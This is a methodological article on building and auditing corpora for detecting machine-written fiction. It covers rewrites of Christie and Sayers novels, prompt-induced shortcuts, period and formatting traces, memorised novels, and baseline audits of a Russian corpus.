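The Sayers result is the better evidence about new authors. A detector that depended on Christie's personal habits would do badly on another novelist, as the pet-word detector did when it fell to 50% on Dunn. These classifiers got 94% to 96% of the Sayers texts right, no worse than on Christie, so most of what they had learned was not specific to Christie.

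### From accuracy to false accusations

Accuracy on Sayers combines two kinds of error, missed rewrites and wrongly flagged human pages, which don't matter equally to a publisher. When a test set has one rewrite for each human excerpt, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of human texts correctly left unflagged. At 94% accuracy, the false negative and false positive rates therefore add up to 12%. The detector might have missed 12% of the rewrites and flagged no human pages, or caught every rewrite and flagged 12% of Sayers's own pages. At 96%, the two rates add up to 8%.

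The same arithmetic limits accuracy on the new Christie novel. On a balanced set, a classifier with 86% recall can reach at most 93% accuracy, even if it never flags a human page, and one with 82% recall can reach at most 91%. So when trained on three novels, neither classifier could have matched its headline accuracy of over 95% on this book.

These losses matter less than they seem to when judging a whole manuscript. Suppose a publisher cuts a novel into 400 excerpts and runs the detector on each. At 82% recall, it would flag about 328 excerpts of a machine-made novel. At the worst false positive rate compatible with the Sayers result, it would flag 48 excerpts of a human one. A cut-off anywhere near 200 would easily separate the two. But this only works if those rates hold for the novel being tested. If the detector mistakes an author's style for machine writing, it will flag many of her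 excerpts, and testing more of them will only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

### What Sayers shares with Christie

Sayers wrote in the same genre, country and decades as Christie. Her text (DLS1) also went through the same preparation, and the same generator rewrote it. If a detector had learned to recognize a fault caused by any of these shared conditions, DLS1 would have had that fault too, and the score would have stayed high.

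A detector that relied on the "to-day" shortcut could therefore score as well on both novels as one that had learned a lasting trait of machine prose, so we cannot tell from these two tests which of the two a detector has learned.

Faults in preparation are hidden in the same way. If a cleaning script left odd spacing in the human excerpts and the generator returned tidy text, a detector could tell the two apart by spacing alone in every set that went through the script. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but a high score on DLS1 is no evidence against it.

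A better test for the publisher's purpose would use a recent crime novel, published after the detector was trained, and rewrites of it. A 1920s romance would also be useful, because it would change the genre but keep the period. If the detector did well on the romance and badly on the recent novel, the researcher would know to check spelling and dated idiom first.

### A newer generator and texts without an original

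In one check, McGlinchey and Barclay tested their detector on rewrites by GPT-4o, a newer model from the same company as GPT-3.5, and the score fell to 89.25%. This was about five points below the results on familiar text, a larger drop than they found when they changed the author.

The human pages are the same whichever model does the rewriting, so changing the model should affect only recall. In a balanced test set, each point of accuracy lost then means two points of recall lost, so a fall in accuracy from 94.5% to 89.25% would mean that the detector missed 10 or 11 more machine texts in every 100. A publisher could expect this kind of loss to recur, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old and people who make sham books will use whichever model is current.

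Rewriting is also an unusual way to make a sham book. Someone who wants to sell a false Christie would more likely ask a model for a new story in her style than have it rewrite one of her novels page by page. The test sets closest to the first case were two collections of only 20 and 24 texts, generated from prompts alone. A detector that gets one text in ten wrong would still label all 20 correctly about 12% of the time, and all 24 about 8% of the time, so even a perfect score on these sets would be weak evidence that a detector works on prompt-only fiction.

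### Human readers

The researchers also gave ten excerpts to 19 people, who identified the source correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The classifiers did much better, which is a good reason to want such a tool but does not show what it has learned. Readers may overlook a real trait of machine prose, such as a slightly wider choice of verbs, or an incidental difference, such as a missing hyphen in "to-day". A classifier that counts words can use either one if it separates the two halves of the corpus.

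### Later work on fiction

McGlinchey and Barclay put their classifier online under the name AI Detective. They called it a proof of concept and a first step towards reliable tools for editors and publishers, which fairly describes what their tests support. No later study appears to have run the same detector on other fiction. Both researchers worked on the follow-up by Suvanto and colleagues, which trained new classifiers on twelve novels by Christie and Sayers. *Whose Body?* was one of them, so it could no longer serve as an unseen novel, and the paper reports no replacement. It leaves other generators, genres and prompts to future work.

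Other groups have also built detectors. *StoryScope* (2026) is a much larger study of AI fiction. *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts* (Pawłowski and Walkowiak, 2026) studied twentieth-century fiction in French, with 744 human samples from 22 authors and 3,255 machine texts from five models. Its method compares texts by how often they use the most frequent words and gives each text the majority label of its five nearest neighbours. With the 100 most frequent words, the method separated human from machine texts with 96.85% accuracy.

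That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 81% of the texts were machine-written, so a program that labeled every text machine-written would have scored 81%. The method misclassified about 126 texts. If all of them were human samples, it wrongly flagged one human sample in six.

The paper describes no held-out authors, and each novel supplied about ten samples. Using the same 100 words, the method also identified the author correctly for 73% of the human samples, so a sample's nearest neighbours are often other pages by the same writer. A novelist outside the corpus would have no pages in it to help the method classify her writing as human.

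## Making the machine-written texts without giving away the label

Researchers can download the human texts for a fiction corpus, but they have to generate the machine texts themselves. They choose a generator, a prompt and a length, and each choice can leave a trace that appears in every machine text and no human one. A detector can use that trace as a shortcut, and an ordinary test set will not reveal the problem.

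### Four ways to make a machine text

Most of the machine texts in the Christie study were rewrites. Researchers can also give the generator the start of a human text to continue, a prompt inferred from a human text, or only an instruction.

| Method | What the generator receives | What stays equal | What can give the label away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | A human excerpt and an instruction to reword it | Names, events, topic, roughly the length | Synonyms, rearranged sentences, modern wording in place of period wording |
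| Continuation | The start of a human text | Names, setting and tense, at least at first | Position in the story; drift away from the author's subject |
| Inferred prompt | A description of a human text: plot, tone, length | Topic, length, often the names | Whatever the description leaves out, such as dialogue |
| Prompt-only | An instruction, such as a request for a detective story | The genre at most | Stock names and settings, length, miniature plots with a beginning and an end |

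For part of the Czech corpus in *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), researchers gave the generator the first paragraph of a human text and asked for the next 2,000 words. They added "Write the actual text only", which discourages a model from adding a greeting or closing comment. A continuation of a Christie novel made this way would start with her characters and setting. But if every prompt uses a novel's first paragraph, the machine texts all come from near the start of a story, where authors introduce people and places, while the human excerpts come from the whole book. Starting each continuation at a random point in the novel avoids this. A generator may also have memorised a famous novel and reproduce its next lines, which would put human sentences among the machine texts. Searching for long runs of words shared with the original will find them.

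For Wikipedia and news articles, the same researchers gave the generator only a topic. Method and genre therefore change together in their corpus, so if a detector did better on news than on the continued texts, either could be the reason.

Pangram, a company that sells a detector, infers a prompt from each human text. The prompt names the text's topic and asks for about the same number of words. The company's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) explains that if researchers simply ask a model for as many documents as they have human ones, a detector can learn the model's preferred topics, usual length and default level of sophistication.

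This also works for literary fiction. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), researchers took 280 paragraphs of New Yorker flash fiction by writers such as Alice Munro and Annie Ernaux. A language model extracted each paragraph's plot, tone, style and length, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new paragraphs from those descriptions. The generator is not given the original text, so it cannot reuse phrases as a rewrite can. But if the description reduces a page of conversation to two lines of plot, the generator may write narration instead, and the detector could learn that quotation marks indicate a human author.

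### Names and settings in prompt-only stories

When a prompt leaves the content open, current models write similar stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five short prompts such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of eleven words, including "keeper", "Mara", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3%.

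Human novelists rarely use these words. In a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words, compared with 2,428 in the generated stories. In Naive Bayes, that ratio of about 900 would give the name a weight of +6.8, more than eight times the size of the weight on "said" in the earlier example.

A program that flagged any text containing one of these eleven words would catch 88.3% of the stories. Together the words make up about 82 of every million words in the novels, so a human passage of 640 words, the average length of the stories, would contain one at most about 5% of the time. On a balanced test set the program would therefore be right more than 91% of the time without measuring anything about the prose. It would miss nearly every rewrite of a Christie novel, because a rewrite keeps her characters and few of them are lighthouse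 keepers. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, although they counted words only for the simple ones.

Banning the names that models are known to overuse does not solve the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. Without a ban, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When given a list of forbidden names, the models repeated new ones instead, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half. In a detection corpus, the detector could then use the new names as a shortcut, and the researcher would not know about it. Putting the names from a human excerpt into the prompt is safer, because the human and machine-written texts then have the same character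 names.

Prompt-only texts can also differ from human excerpts in how they begin and end. A model asked for 100 words of detective fiction tends to write a complete story, whereas a human excerpt starts and stops in the middle of a scene. If the researcher instead asks for a long scene and cuts it with the script used on the novels, the machine and human excerpts start and stop in the same way.

### Twelve novels rewritten by GPT-4.1

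Rewriting avoids invented names, but the wording of the instruction can leave its own traces in the text. In a paper released in January 2026, Suvanto and colleagues studied rewrites of six novels by Christie and six by Sayers. They removed page numbers and chapter headings and cut the text at full stops into excerpts of about 100 words, drawing each excerpt's maximum length at random between 92 and 125 words so that lengths would vary. GPT-4.1 rewrote each of the 8,068 excerpts once.

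The prompt cast the model as an author of crime novels and instructed it to write a new text that has the same key details, "appears structurally different to the original" and has about the same number of spaces. The researchers had found that the model matched lengths more reliably by counting spaces than by counting words. They describe the rewriting as preserving the excerpt's style, but the prompt they print does not mention style. In one of their examples, Sayers's "One was a terrible crockery-smasher" becomes "One of them had a habit of breaking dishes". Sayers wrote that "Miss Whittaker gave her notice", meaning that she dismissed the maid, but in the rewrite Miss Whittaker herself resigns.

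They put 70% of the texts in the training set, 15% in validation and 15% in the test set, and they describe no grouping by novel. Each novel supplied about 670 excerpts on average, so a random split would put some 470 in training and 100 in the test set, and the classifiers would be tested on new excerpts from novels they were trained on. They also don't describe keeping an original and its rewrite together. If they assigned the texts independently, about 70% of the test rewrites had their original in the training set. With only one rewrite per excerpt, this overlap tends to lower the score, so it is unlikely to explain the high accuracy.

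Five classifiers, all using counts of single words and punctuation marks, reached 93.1% to 98.1% accuracy on the test set. The best, a linear classifier designed so that people can read its weights, got about 45 of some 2,420 texts wrong, and Naive Bayes got about 50 wrong. The weakest was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

Human judges did no better than chance. The researchers showed 119 people five pairs of texts, each an original and its rewrite, and gave them 90 seconds per pair to pick the machine-written one. They were right 297 times out of 595, or 49.9%. Few were native speakers of English, so practised readers of detective fiction might do somewhat better.

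Suvanto and colleagues also checked whether preparing the texts had left traces that could give away the label. They standardised quotation marks and dashes. In a separate run they removed all punctuation and capital letters, which did not discernibly change accuracy. They did not give the classifiers text length as a feature. The rewrites in the test set averaged 132 tokens and the originals 138. If both sets of lengths are roughly bell-shaped, a detector that used only length would have an AUROC of about 0.57, far too low to explain the result. The classifiers must therefore have relied on the choice of words.

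### From the instruction to the features

The researchers selected words that occurred at least 100 times per million in one half and at least three times as often there as in the other. They labelled the resulting 190 words by hand according to why their frequency differed between the halves, giving some words more than one label. Of the 208 labels, 197 were for kinds of rephrasing, such as using a different verb, adjective or noun with much the same meaning. Only eight were for dated spelling or for differences between British and American English.

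Speech tags are the clearest case. Where Christie and Sayers wrote "said", GPT-4.1 often wrote "remarked", "responded" or "mentioned". Of the 17 speech verbs among the 190 words, 14 were more typical of the rewrites. Plain adjectives such as "good", "bad" and "beautiful" were more typical of the originals, and the rewrites used a wider range of synonyms instead.

Entropy measures this variety. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the different words in a text, where p is the word's share of the text. The entropy of four speech tags is 0 bits if an author uses "said" for all of them, and 2 bits if a generator uses "said", "remarked", "replied" and "exclaimed" once each. Two bits is also the entropy of an even choice among four words. Over all words, the originals had an entropy of 8.875 bits and the rewrites 9.164. The rewrites' entropy is 0.29 bits higher, as if GPT-4.1 had chosen from a vocabulary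 2^0.29 ≈ 1.22 times as large.

Much of this follows from the prompt. A human editor told to keep the details of a passage but make it "structurally different" would also use words like "remarked" and "exquisite". An inexpensive test would be to ask people to rewrite a hundred excerpts under the same instruction and run the detector on the results. If it flagged most of them, it would have learned to recognise text rewritten under that instruction, whether by a person or a machine.

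Other differences come from when the texts were written. "Exited" occurs 61 times in the training rewrites and never in the originals, and it was little used in English before about 1960. In Naive Bayes it would have a weight of about +4.1, enough to decide the classification of most excerpts that contain it. But at most 61 of some 5,650 training rewrites, about 1%, contain the word, so it can't have decided many classifications. Many rare period words together could have a larger effect.

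The rewrites of Christie kept Poirot's name but mostly removed his French, so "mon ami" became "my friend". A detector can therefore learn to treat his French phrases, but not his name, as a sign of human writing.

The table below gives a probable source for each kind of difference and a corpus that would test that guess by changing only one thing.

| Difference in the rewrites | Probable source | Corpus that would test it |
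|---|---|---|
| "Remarked" for "said", more synonyms | The instruction to make the text different | The same novels and generator, with a prompt that does not ask for a different text |
| "Exited", "today" | The period of the novels | Rewrites of British crime novels from the 2020s |
| "Realize" for "realise", "around" for "round" | The authors' nationality and the generator's American usage | Rewrites of American novels from the same decades |
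| "My friend" for "mon ami" | Poirot | Christie's novels without him |
| More participles, more nouns formed from verbs | Possibly the generator | The same novels and prompt, with other generators |

Better prompting is unlikely to remove the period differences. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a contemporary model examples of period prose did not make its output consistent with period style. Fine-tuning (training the model further on period texts) produced output that an automated judge accepted, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose.

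Correcting the spelling would not be enough either, because the phrasing also differs. *Chronologic* (2026) compares two answers to a question about what makes blood flow. An 1888 medical textbook uses the phrase "real cause", while a current model uses "primary driver", which is rare before 1960 although both words are much older. A researcher who pairs 1920s novels with a current generator should therefore assume that the human and machine texts differ in period, and should not claim that a detector recognizes machine writing when it may only be recognizing the period.

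### Removing the most telling words

Suvanto and colleagues tested whether their best classifier depended on a few words. Starting with the most frequent word, they set the words' weights to zero one at a time and measured accuracy after each step. When they did this only to words with large weights, such as "said", "little", "got" and "good", zeroing 100 of them lowered accuracy from 98% to about 88%. Errors on the test set rose from about 45 to about 290, but the classifier was still far better than the human judges.

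The researchers conclude that the evidence is spread over many words and that this makes the classifier robust. Their test, which removed words from the classifier, supports the first claim. It doesn't show that the classifier is robust on other texts, because one instruction can change hundreds of words at once. An instruction to make a passage different affects its verbs, adjectives, nouns and conjunctions together, and the roughly 30,000 words that kept their weights came from texts written under the same instruction. Only texts made with another prompt can show how well the classifier would work without that instruction.

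### Whether other prompts stay detectable

Suvanto and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model to reword text may have encouraged it to use synonyms. They suggest instead having it write a scene from a brief outline or continue a sample of human text. In preliminary experiments with such methods, they found that the machine text still seemed highly detectable, but they give no figures and say more work is needed.

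A classifier trained separately on each kind of text could do well on each by relying on different words, such as "remarked" for rewrites and "Elias" for prompt-only stories. The reply therefore leaves open whether a detector trained on rewrites would also catch a novel written from an outline. A publisher needs to know this, and the researchers do not report that test.

Research on other corpora shows that the prompt used to generate the machine texts can matter a great deal. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, studied a detector trained on HC3, an early corpus of answers to the same questions by people and by ChatGPT. They found that it relied on features that appeared in ChatGPT's answers only under the kind of prompt used to build the corpus. Its scores fell when the instructions changed. When texts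 made with different instructions were added to its training, it also improved on other generators and tasks. A perplexity detector, which had no training prompt to learn from, did worse on some of the new texts as well, so shortcuts explain only part of the fall.

HC3 also has web-scraping errors that make the human texts in two of its sources trivial to spot, so *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) dropped those sources. One of them, a set of Reddit answers, makes up about 80% of the corpus. Later benchmarks are larger, but *LLMTrace* (2025) lists narrow prompt diversity among the common limits of the best-known ones.

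Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, compared six kinds of prompt. They used each with seven generators to write counterparts to 12,000 human abstracts, news stories, reviews and answers, 504,000 machine texts in all. They trained a separate detector for each combination of generator, prompt and type of text. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the training and test prompts were the same, and switching to a different prompt usually changed it little.

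The exception was a prompt that first showed the generator three human texts from the same source. Accuracy dropped to between 80% and 89% when this prompt was new to the detector, and also when the detector had trained on this prompt and was tested on the others. Showing the generator a single human text and asking for a similar style had only a minor effect.

Two other tests found that changing the prompt had small effects. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) compared machine-written peer reviews made with a standard prompt to reviews in which the model played a type of reviewer, such as "conservative" or "nitpicky". Detectors calibrated on the standard prompt caught nearly as many of the role-played reviews. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors on continuations of forum posts and tested them on direct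 replies, then did the reverse. The match between the generators in training and testing mattered more than the form of the prompt.

Changing the wording of a prompt, or the role the model plays, seems to reduce a detector's performance only slightly unless someone chooses the change to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Performance drops more when the generator works from much more human text than it did for the detector's training data. A corpus with ten phrasings of "rewrite this passage" therefore has less variety than it appears to.

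### Rewriting against free generation

In August 2026, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* made the largest comparison of AI-written and AI-edited texts. Its researchers had eight models write texts in five fields, including stories, and had three of those models edit human texts using 31 prompts, such as "Paraphrase this". They measured 14 features of style in every text and trained logistic regression on those measurements.

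The entropy of the generated texts was on average one standard deviation above that of the human texts, and their lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, was two standard deviations above. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. As a result, the classifier separated generated from human text with an AUROC of 0.97, but edited from human text with an AUROC of only 0.80, even when trained to do so.

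A detector does much worse on kinds of machine text it wasn't trained on. The classifier trained on generated text flagged only 32% of the edited texts in which 60% to 80% of the words had changed, and 8.5% of those in which 20% or less had changed. A publisher whose detector was trained only on stories generated from a prompt alone would probably miss most manuscripts that a model had reworked from a human draft.

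The drop in entropy after editing seems to contradict Suvanto and colleagues, whose rewrites had more entropy than the originals, but the two teams measured entropy differently. Suvanto and colleagues pooled all the excerpts in each half. The August study computed entropy for each document, which usually gives shorter texts lower scores, and its paraphrases tended to be shorter than their sources. "Paraphrase this" is also a milder instruction than asking for a structurally different text. Editing left the entropy of stories almost unchanged.

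CoAT, a Russian corpus of 246,000 texts with thirteen generators, shows a similar ranking. Detectors reached an accuracy of 0.621 on machine translations, 0.768 on paraphrases and 0.99 on free generation, in which a model continued the beginning of a text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* attributes these figures to how the texts were produced. Length is another possible cause. The translations and paraphrases in CoAT are 5 to 25 tokens long and the free generations 85 to 400, and detectors did better on longer texts across the whole corpus. The generators were also older models that often repeated themselves in long texts, which made free generation easier to detect than it would be now.

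Given these results, 98% on rewrites of about 100 words is surprisingly high. The instruction to make the rewrites different may have helped, but it need not be the whole explanation, because a classifier that uses the words themselves can detect milder rewriting too. EditLens, a neural detector trained to recognise edited text, reached an AUROC of 0.97 on the same edited texts that the 14 measures detected poorly.

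### A procedure for the machine half

1. Write four prompts that differ in what the generator receives: a full excerpt, the start of one, a description of one, and only a genre with a list of character names. Ask for a rewrite in plain terms, without demanding that it differ from the original.
2. Choose three generators from different companies, including a current one. Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, matters less. In the August study, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 for one model changed accuracy by less than three points.
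3. For the training authors, use only three of the prompts and two of the generators. Assign these six combinations to the excerpts at random, so that no author or novel is tied to one prompt.
4. For the held-out authors, make a text with all twelve combinations from each test excerpt.
5. Strip everything that a chat assistant adds around the text. Xia and colleagues removed openings such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!", section titles, bullet points, placeholders in square brackets and notes about how the model had written the text.
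6. Put both halves through the same script for quotation marks, dashes, spaces and line breaks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found scientific corpora in which line breaks and three other formatting features separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.996. For detectors trained on such corpora, normalising the format first raised the average F1 on clean outside texts from 0.33 to 0.65.
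7. Match lengths pair by pair. Regenerate any machine text that is more than about 5% longer or shorter than its human excerpt, then compare the average and the spread of the two halves, since equal averages can hide a difference in spread.

The twelve combinations for the held-out authors fall into four groups. The recall figures here are invented.

| | Prompt seen in training | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
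| Generator seen in training | 95% | 82% |
| New generator | 90% | 74% |

The false positive rate is the same in all four cells. Here a new prompt lowers recall by 13 points and a new generator lowers it by 5, so the researcher would learn more from adding another kind of prompt than from adding another model. A publisher rarely knows which model or prompt produced a manuscript, so the 74% in the last cell is the best guide to what share of machine-written submissions the detector would catch.

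## Choosing the human texts and checking the corpus for shortcuts

Researchers usually build the human half of a corpus from existing texts that are easy to obtain and certain to be human. For fiction, these are often old novels by a few famous authors, copied from one online library. The machine texts have a different origin, so any trace of the human texts' age, authors or library can reveal which texts are human, however carefully the researcher prompted the generator.

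### What the human texts have in common

If one or two novelists wrote all the human texts, a detector can learn their habits, as the pet-word detector did. Adding writers helps, but ten novelists who all wrote country-house murder mysteries in the 1930s still share a genre, a period and slang.

Researchers often choose old texts because nobody can prove that a novel from 2025 was written without a language model. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, therefore uses only human text that existed before 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT appeared. Using old texts introduces the period shortcut described earlier, but researchers can limit it by choosing novels from the last few years before the cut-off. A thriller from 2019 uses the spelling "today", mentions mobile phones and has much the same idiom as a current model's output.

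An early date does not guarantee a clean human text. About a third of the human passages sampled in the Kazakh study were defective, and only 6 of the 13 educational passages were valid. Some passages read like machine translation and may not be human writing. A researcher should read a random sample of the human half of the corpus before training anything.

Texts from one website also include extra material from the site, such as menus, cookie notices and readers' comments. File formats leave traces too. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that several scientific corpora kept the line breaks of the original abstracts, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the generated abstracts were single blocks of text. In two of these corpora, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine ones, so a program that checked only for a double space would be right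 about 99% of the time.

A scanned novel may contain page numbers, running titles and misread letters, such as "tbe" for "the", and some plain-text editions mark italics with underscores. Generated text contains none of these unless someone asks for them, so a detector could use them as shortcuts.

Cleaning the texts can add new traces that distinguish human from machine writing. The Kazakh researchers replaced e-mail addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, which then occurred only in human texts. In *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, a cleaning step removed user names from machine-written posts but left the retweet markers before them. These leftover markers appeared in 10.8% of machine posts and in no human ones.

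### Novels that language models have already read

Famous novels cause a different problem, because language models have probably seen them in training. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examines how much of such books, including *The Great Gatsby*, researchers can recover from a model.

Memorisation can cause a detector that relies on perplexity to flag human writing as machine-generated. Suppose a language model gives each word of an unfamiliar novel a probability of 1 in 40, so that the perplexity is 40. If the model has memorised half the words of a famous passage and gives each of those a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the passage drops to √(40 × 1/0.9), or about 6.7. A machine rewrite of the passage, with its new wording, might have a perplexity of 15. A detector that flags texts below a perplexity threshold can't flag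 the rewrite without also flagging the human original, whose perplexity is lower.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), the paper that introduced the Binoculars detector, reports this effect. The researchers scored 11 famous texts, and three fell on the machine side of the threshold. The US Constitution was the most machine-like, with a score of 0.76 (lower scores indicate machine writing). Eleven texts are too few to estimate a false positive rate for novels, but the effect applies to any book that a model has seen many times. A test on Christie could therefore make a predictability-based detector look worse than it would be on a new writer's manuscript.

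Supervised detectors can have the opposite problem if they are built on a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Hicke and Mimno asked the base version of Llama-3 8b, an open model from Meta, to name the author of each excerpt in their collection of novels from 1839 to 1937, before training it on any of the texts. It named the right author for 33% of all excerpts, 88% of those by Dickens, and 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling novelist of the 1890s whom few people read now. The correlation between accuracy and the length of the author's Wikipedia page was 0.65.

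After further training on the authorship task, the model identified more authors, but even before that training it could name the author of 43% of the excerpts it got right. Holding out a novel therefore does not make it unseen for such a model. A detector built on Llama-3 might call a page of Dickens human because it recognises Dickens, which would not help it judge an unpublished manuscript. Hicke and Mimno tested authorship, not AI detection, so detectors need to be checked for this risk, and its size is unknown. It also varies between models. Flan-T5 XL, a Google model they tested the same way, correctly named the author of only one excerpt.

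The best protection against memorisation is to use human text that no model was trained on. A publisher may have some in its archive, as manuscripts it received before 2022 and never published. If only published books are available, the researcher can prompt the base model to name the author of each excerpt, then report the false positive rate separately for the excerpts it identifies correctly and for the rest. A word-count classifier trained from scratch is a useful comparison because it was not pretrained on any of these books.

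### A Russian corpus whose halves share no source

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, the Russian study mentioned earlier for its error rate on marketing copy, includes a detailed audit of its own corpus. Stanislav Kirichenko, an independent researcher, collected 1,882 documents for the study. The 803 human-written ones were all published before 2022 and came from platforms such as news sites, university repositories and marketing blogs. They consist of 231 pieces of search-engine marketing copy, 180 of literary prose, 167 scientific papers, 152 news articles and 73 translations.

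The 1,079 machine texts came from four generation channels. A channel is a model plus the software used to access it, which may add hidden instructions. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each wrote texts for 45 tasks under three kinds of brief, with two versions of each. One text was missing from the final set. No platform or channel supplied both human and machine texts.

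Kirichenko mainly tested whether the wording of a brief changes how machine-like the same model's writing appears. He compared a neutral brief with one that asked the model to avoid typical features of machine writing. With the second brief, scores from a style index with fixed weights, a trained classifier and a predictability measure all moved towards "human", while scores from a language model acting as judge moved slightly towards "machine". The shifts were small, about 1.8 points out of 100 on the style index. When he left out the features that describe a text's structure, the index moved 2.0 points towards "machine" instead, and the classifier's shift was no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent change in style had therefore come from formatting.

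The classifier was a logistic regression on 22 style features. Kirichenko tested it on 18 grouped splits, each holding out a genre, a topic, a model or some other group. Thirteen of the test sets contained both human and machine texts, so he could calculate an AUROC for those. He then ran several baselines that used much less information.

| Information given to the model | Median AUROC | Median false positive rate |
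|---|---|---|
| Name of the source only | 1.0000 | 100% |
| 22 style features | 0.9973 | 3.8% |
| Four format features | 0.9775 | 1.2% |
| Genre only | 0.67 | 100% |
| Length only | 0.44 | 63% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.36 | not calculated |

The format features measure markup, such as bold phrases, and the share of a text that lies outside ordinary prose. They do not measure word choice, yet they separate the two halves nearly as well as the style features do. The source name separates them perfectly. A detector does not see that name, but it can use any trace of the source left in the text instead. We therefore cannot tell from the AUROC of 0.9973 how much the classifier has learned about machine writing.

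### How a perfect ranking can flag every human text

In the median split, the source-only model ranked every machine text above every human text, but it also flagged every human text as machine-written. This is an extreme case of the earlier example in which an unfamiliar novel's style shifted every score but left the AUROC unchanged.

The study always kept the scientific papers, news articles and translations out of training, so the model had no information about their platforms. Many of the test sets, however, contained machine texts from channels that were in the training data. The invented weights below illustrate the effect.

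1. In training, the model learns a weight of +5 for each machine channel and −5 for each human platform. It also learns a bias of +0.6, which is above zero partly because most of the training texts are machine-written.
2. A test text from a known machine channel has a sum of 5 + 0.6 = 5.6 and a score of 0.996.
3. A news article from an unfamiliar platform has no weight, so its sum is only the bias, 0.6, and its score is 0.65.
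4. Every machine text therefore scores 0.996 and every human text 0.65, so the AUROC is 1.0.
5. But 0.65 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model flags every human text and the false positive rate is 100%.

If the bias were −0.6 instead, the news articles would score 0.35 and the false positive rate would be zero, but the AUROC would be the same. The bias, which has nothing to do with the articles themselves, determines whether the detector flags all or none of the human-written articles on a new platform.

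If the machine texts in the test set also came from an unfamiliar channel, every text would score 0.65. The AUROC counts ties as half, so it would be 0.5, the lowest value the study reports for this model.

Grouping the splits by platform did not solve the problem, because the human and machine texts still came from different places. In real use, human and machine manuscripts arrive in the same inbox and often in the same file format, so a detector can't use the source to tell them apart. Kirichenko concludes that future corpora need sources that supply both kinds of text. A corpus of rewrites partly does this, because each novel provides both human excerpts and machine versions of them. But the machine versions still come from a generator and the human ones from a book file, so the researcher has to remove the traces of both.

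### Hyphens, repeated sentences and bold type

Kirichenko removed many such traces before training. Extracting text from university papers in PDF form left in the hyphens that had split words at the ends of lines. He found 6,955 of these hyphens in 124 documents, all human-written. A detector that splits words at hyphens would have received thousands of word fragments that never occur in machine text. The machine half had traces too, as 99 of the DeepSeek texts began by addressing the client who had ordered the article.

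Faulty extraction had also repeated whole sentences. In an early version of the corpus, 97 of 837 human documents had noticeable repetition, compared with none of the machine texts. After corrections, 34 human documents were too short to keep, and 17 of the remaining 803 still had repeated sentences. In ten of those 17, the repetition was confirmed to be an extraction fault.

To test how stable the verdicts were, Kirichenko applied ten kinds of edit to 60 documents and rescored them with every classifier that could fairly judge them, giving 464 verdicts per edit. Repeating some sentences reversed 109 verdicts, all from machine to human. One of the 22 features measures how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies. It was usually higher in the human training texts, and placing identical sentences side by side raises it sharply. Copying a few sentences would therefore help a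 machine text pass as human, at least with this classifier.

The oddest reversal involved a text by Nemotron, which had used markdown, where asterisks around a phrase make it bold. Kirichenko's cleaning script treated bold lines as headings, left them out of the prose it measured, and then deleted the asterisks. One of the ten edits removed the asterisks beforehand. The cleaned text was identical either way, at 14,485 characters, but the script no longer recognised the headings and counted them as prose. The measured prose grew from 5,540 to 5,792 characters, and the number of bold phrases fell from 76 to zero. All six classifiers that scored this text changed their verdict from machine to human, and the probability they gave for machine authorship fell from between 0.97 and 1.00 to between 0.03 and 0.23.

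This is an extreme case, since the same edit reversed only about 2% of verdicts on average. But it shows that the cleaning script is effectively part of the detector. If a publisher trains a detector on one script's output and uses it on manuscripts converted by another, the detector's measured error rates may no longer apply. The script should stay fixed, and its version should be reported with the results.

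### A routine for auditing a corpus

A baseline audit takes little compute because the models are small and need only a few features. Verma compares such tests with an earlier finding about datasets in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models that saw only the second sentence still did much better than chance, so that sentence contained clues to the answer. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm, points out that a random split would not expose such a clue.

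The audit should use the same grouped splits as the detector. The table gives the desired result and the usual response to a bad one.

| Baseline | Good result | If the AUROC is far from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.5, because every source supplies both kinds of text equally | Add sources that supply both, or limit the claim to this corpus |
| Length only | About 0.5 | Match lengths pair by pair |
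| Format only | About 0.5 after cleaning | Find the trace, and put both halves through one script |
| Shuffled labels | About 0.5 over many shuffles | Look for leakage, or for too few groups |

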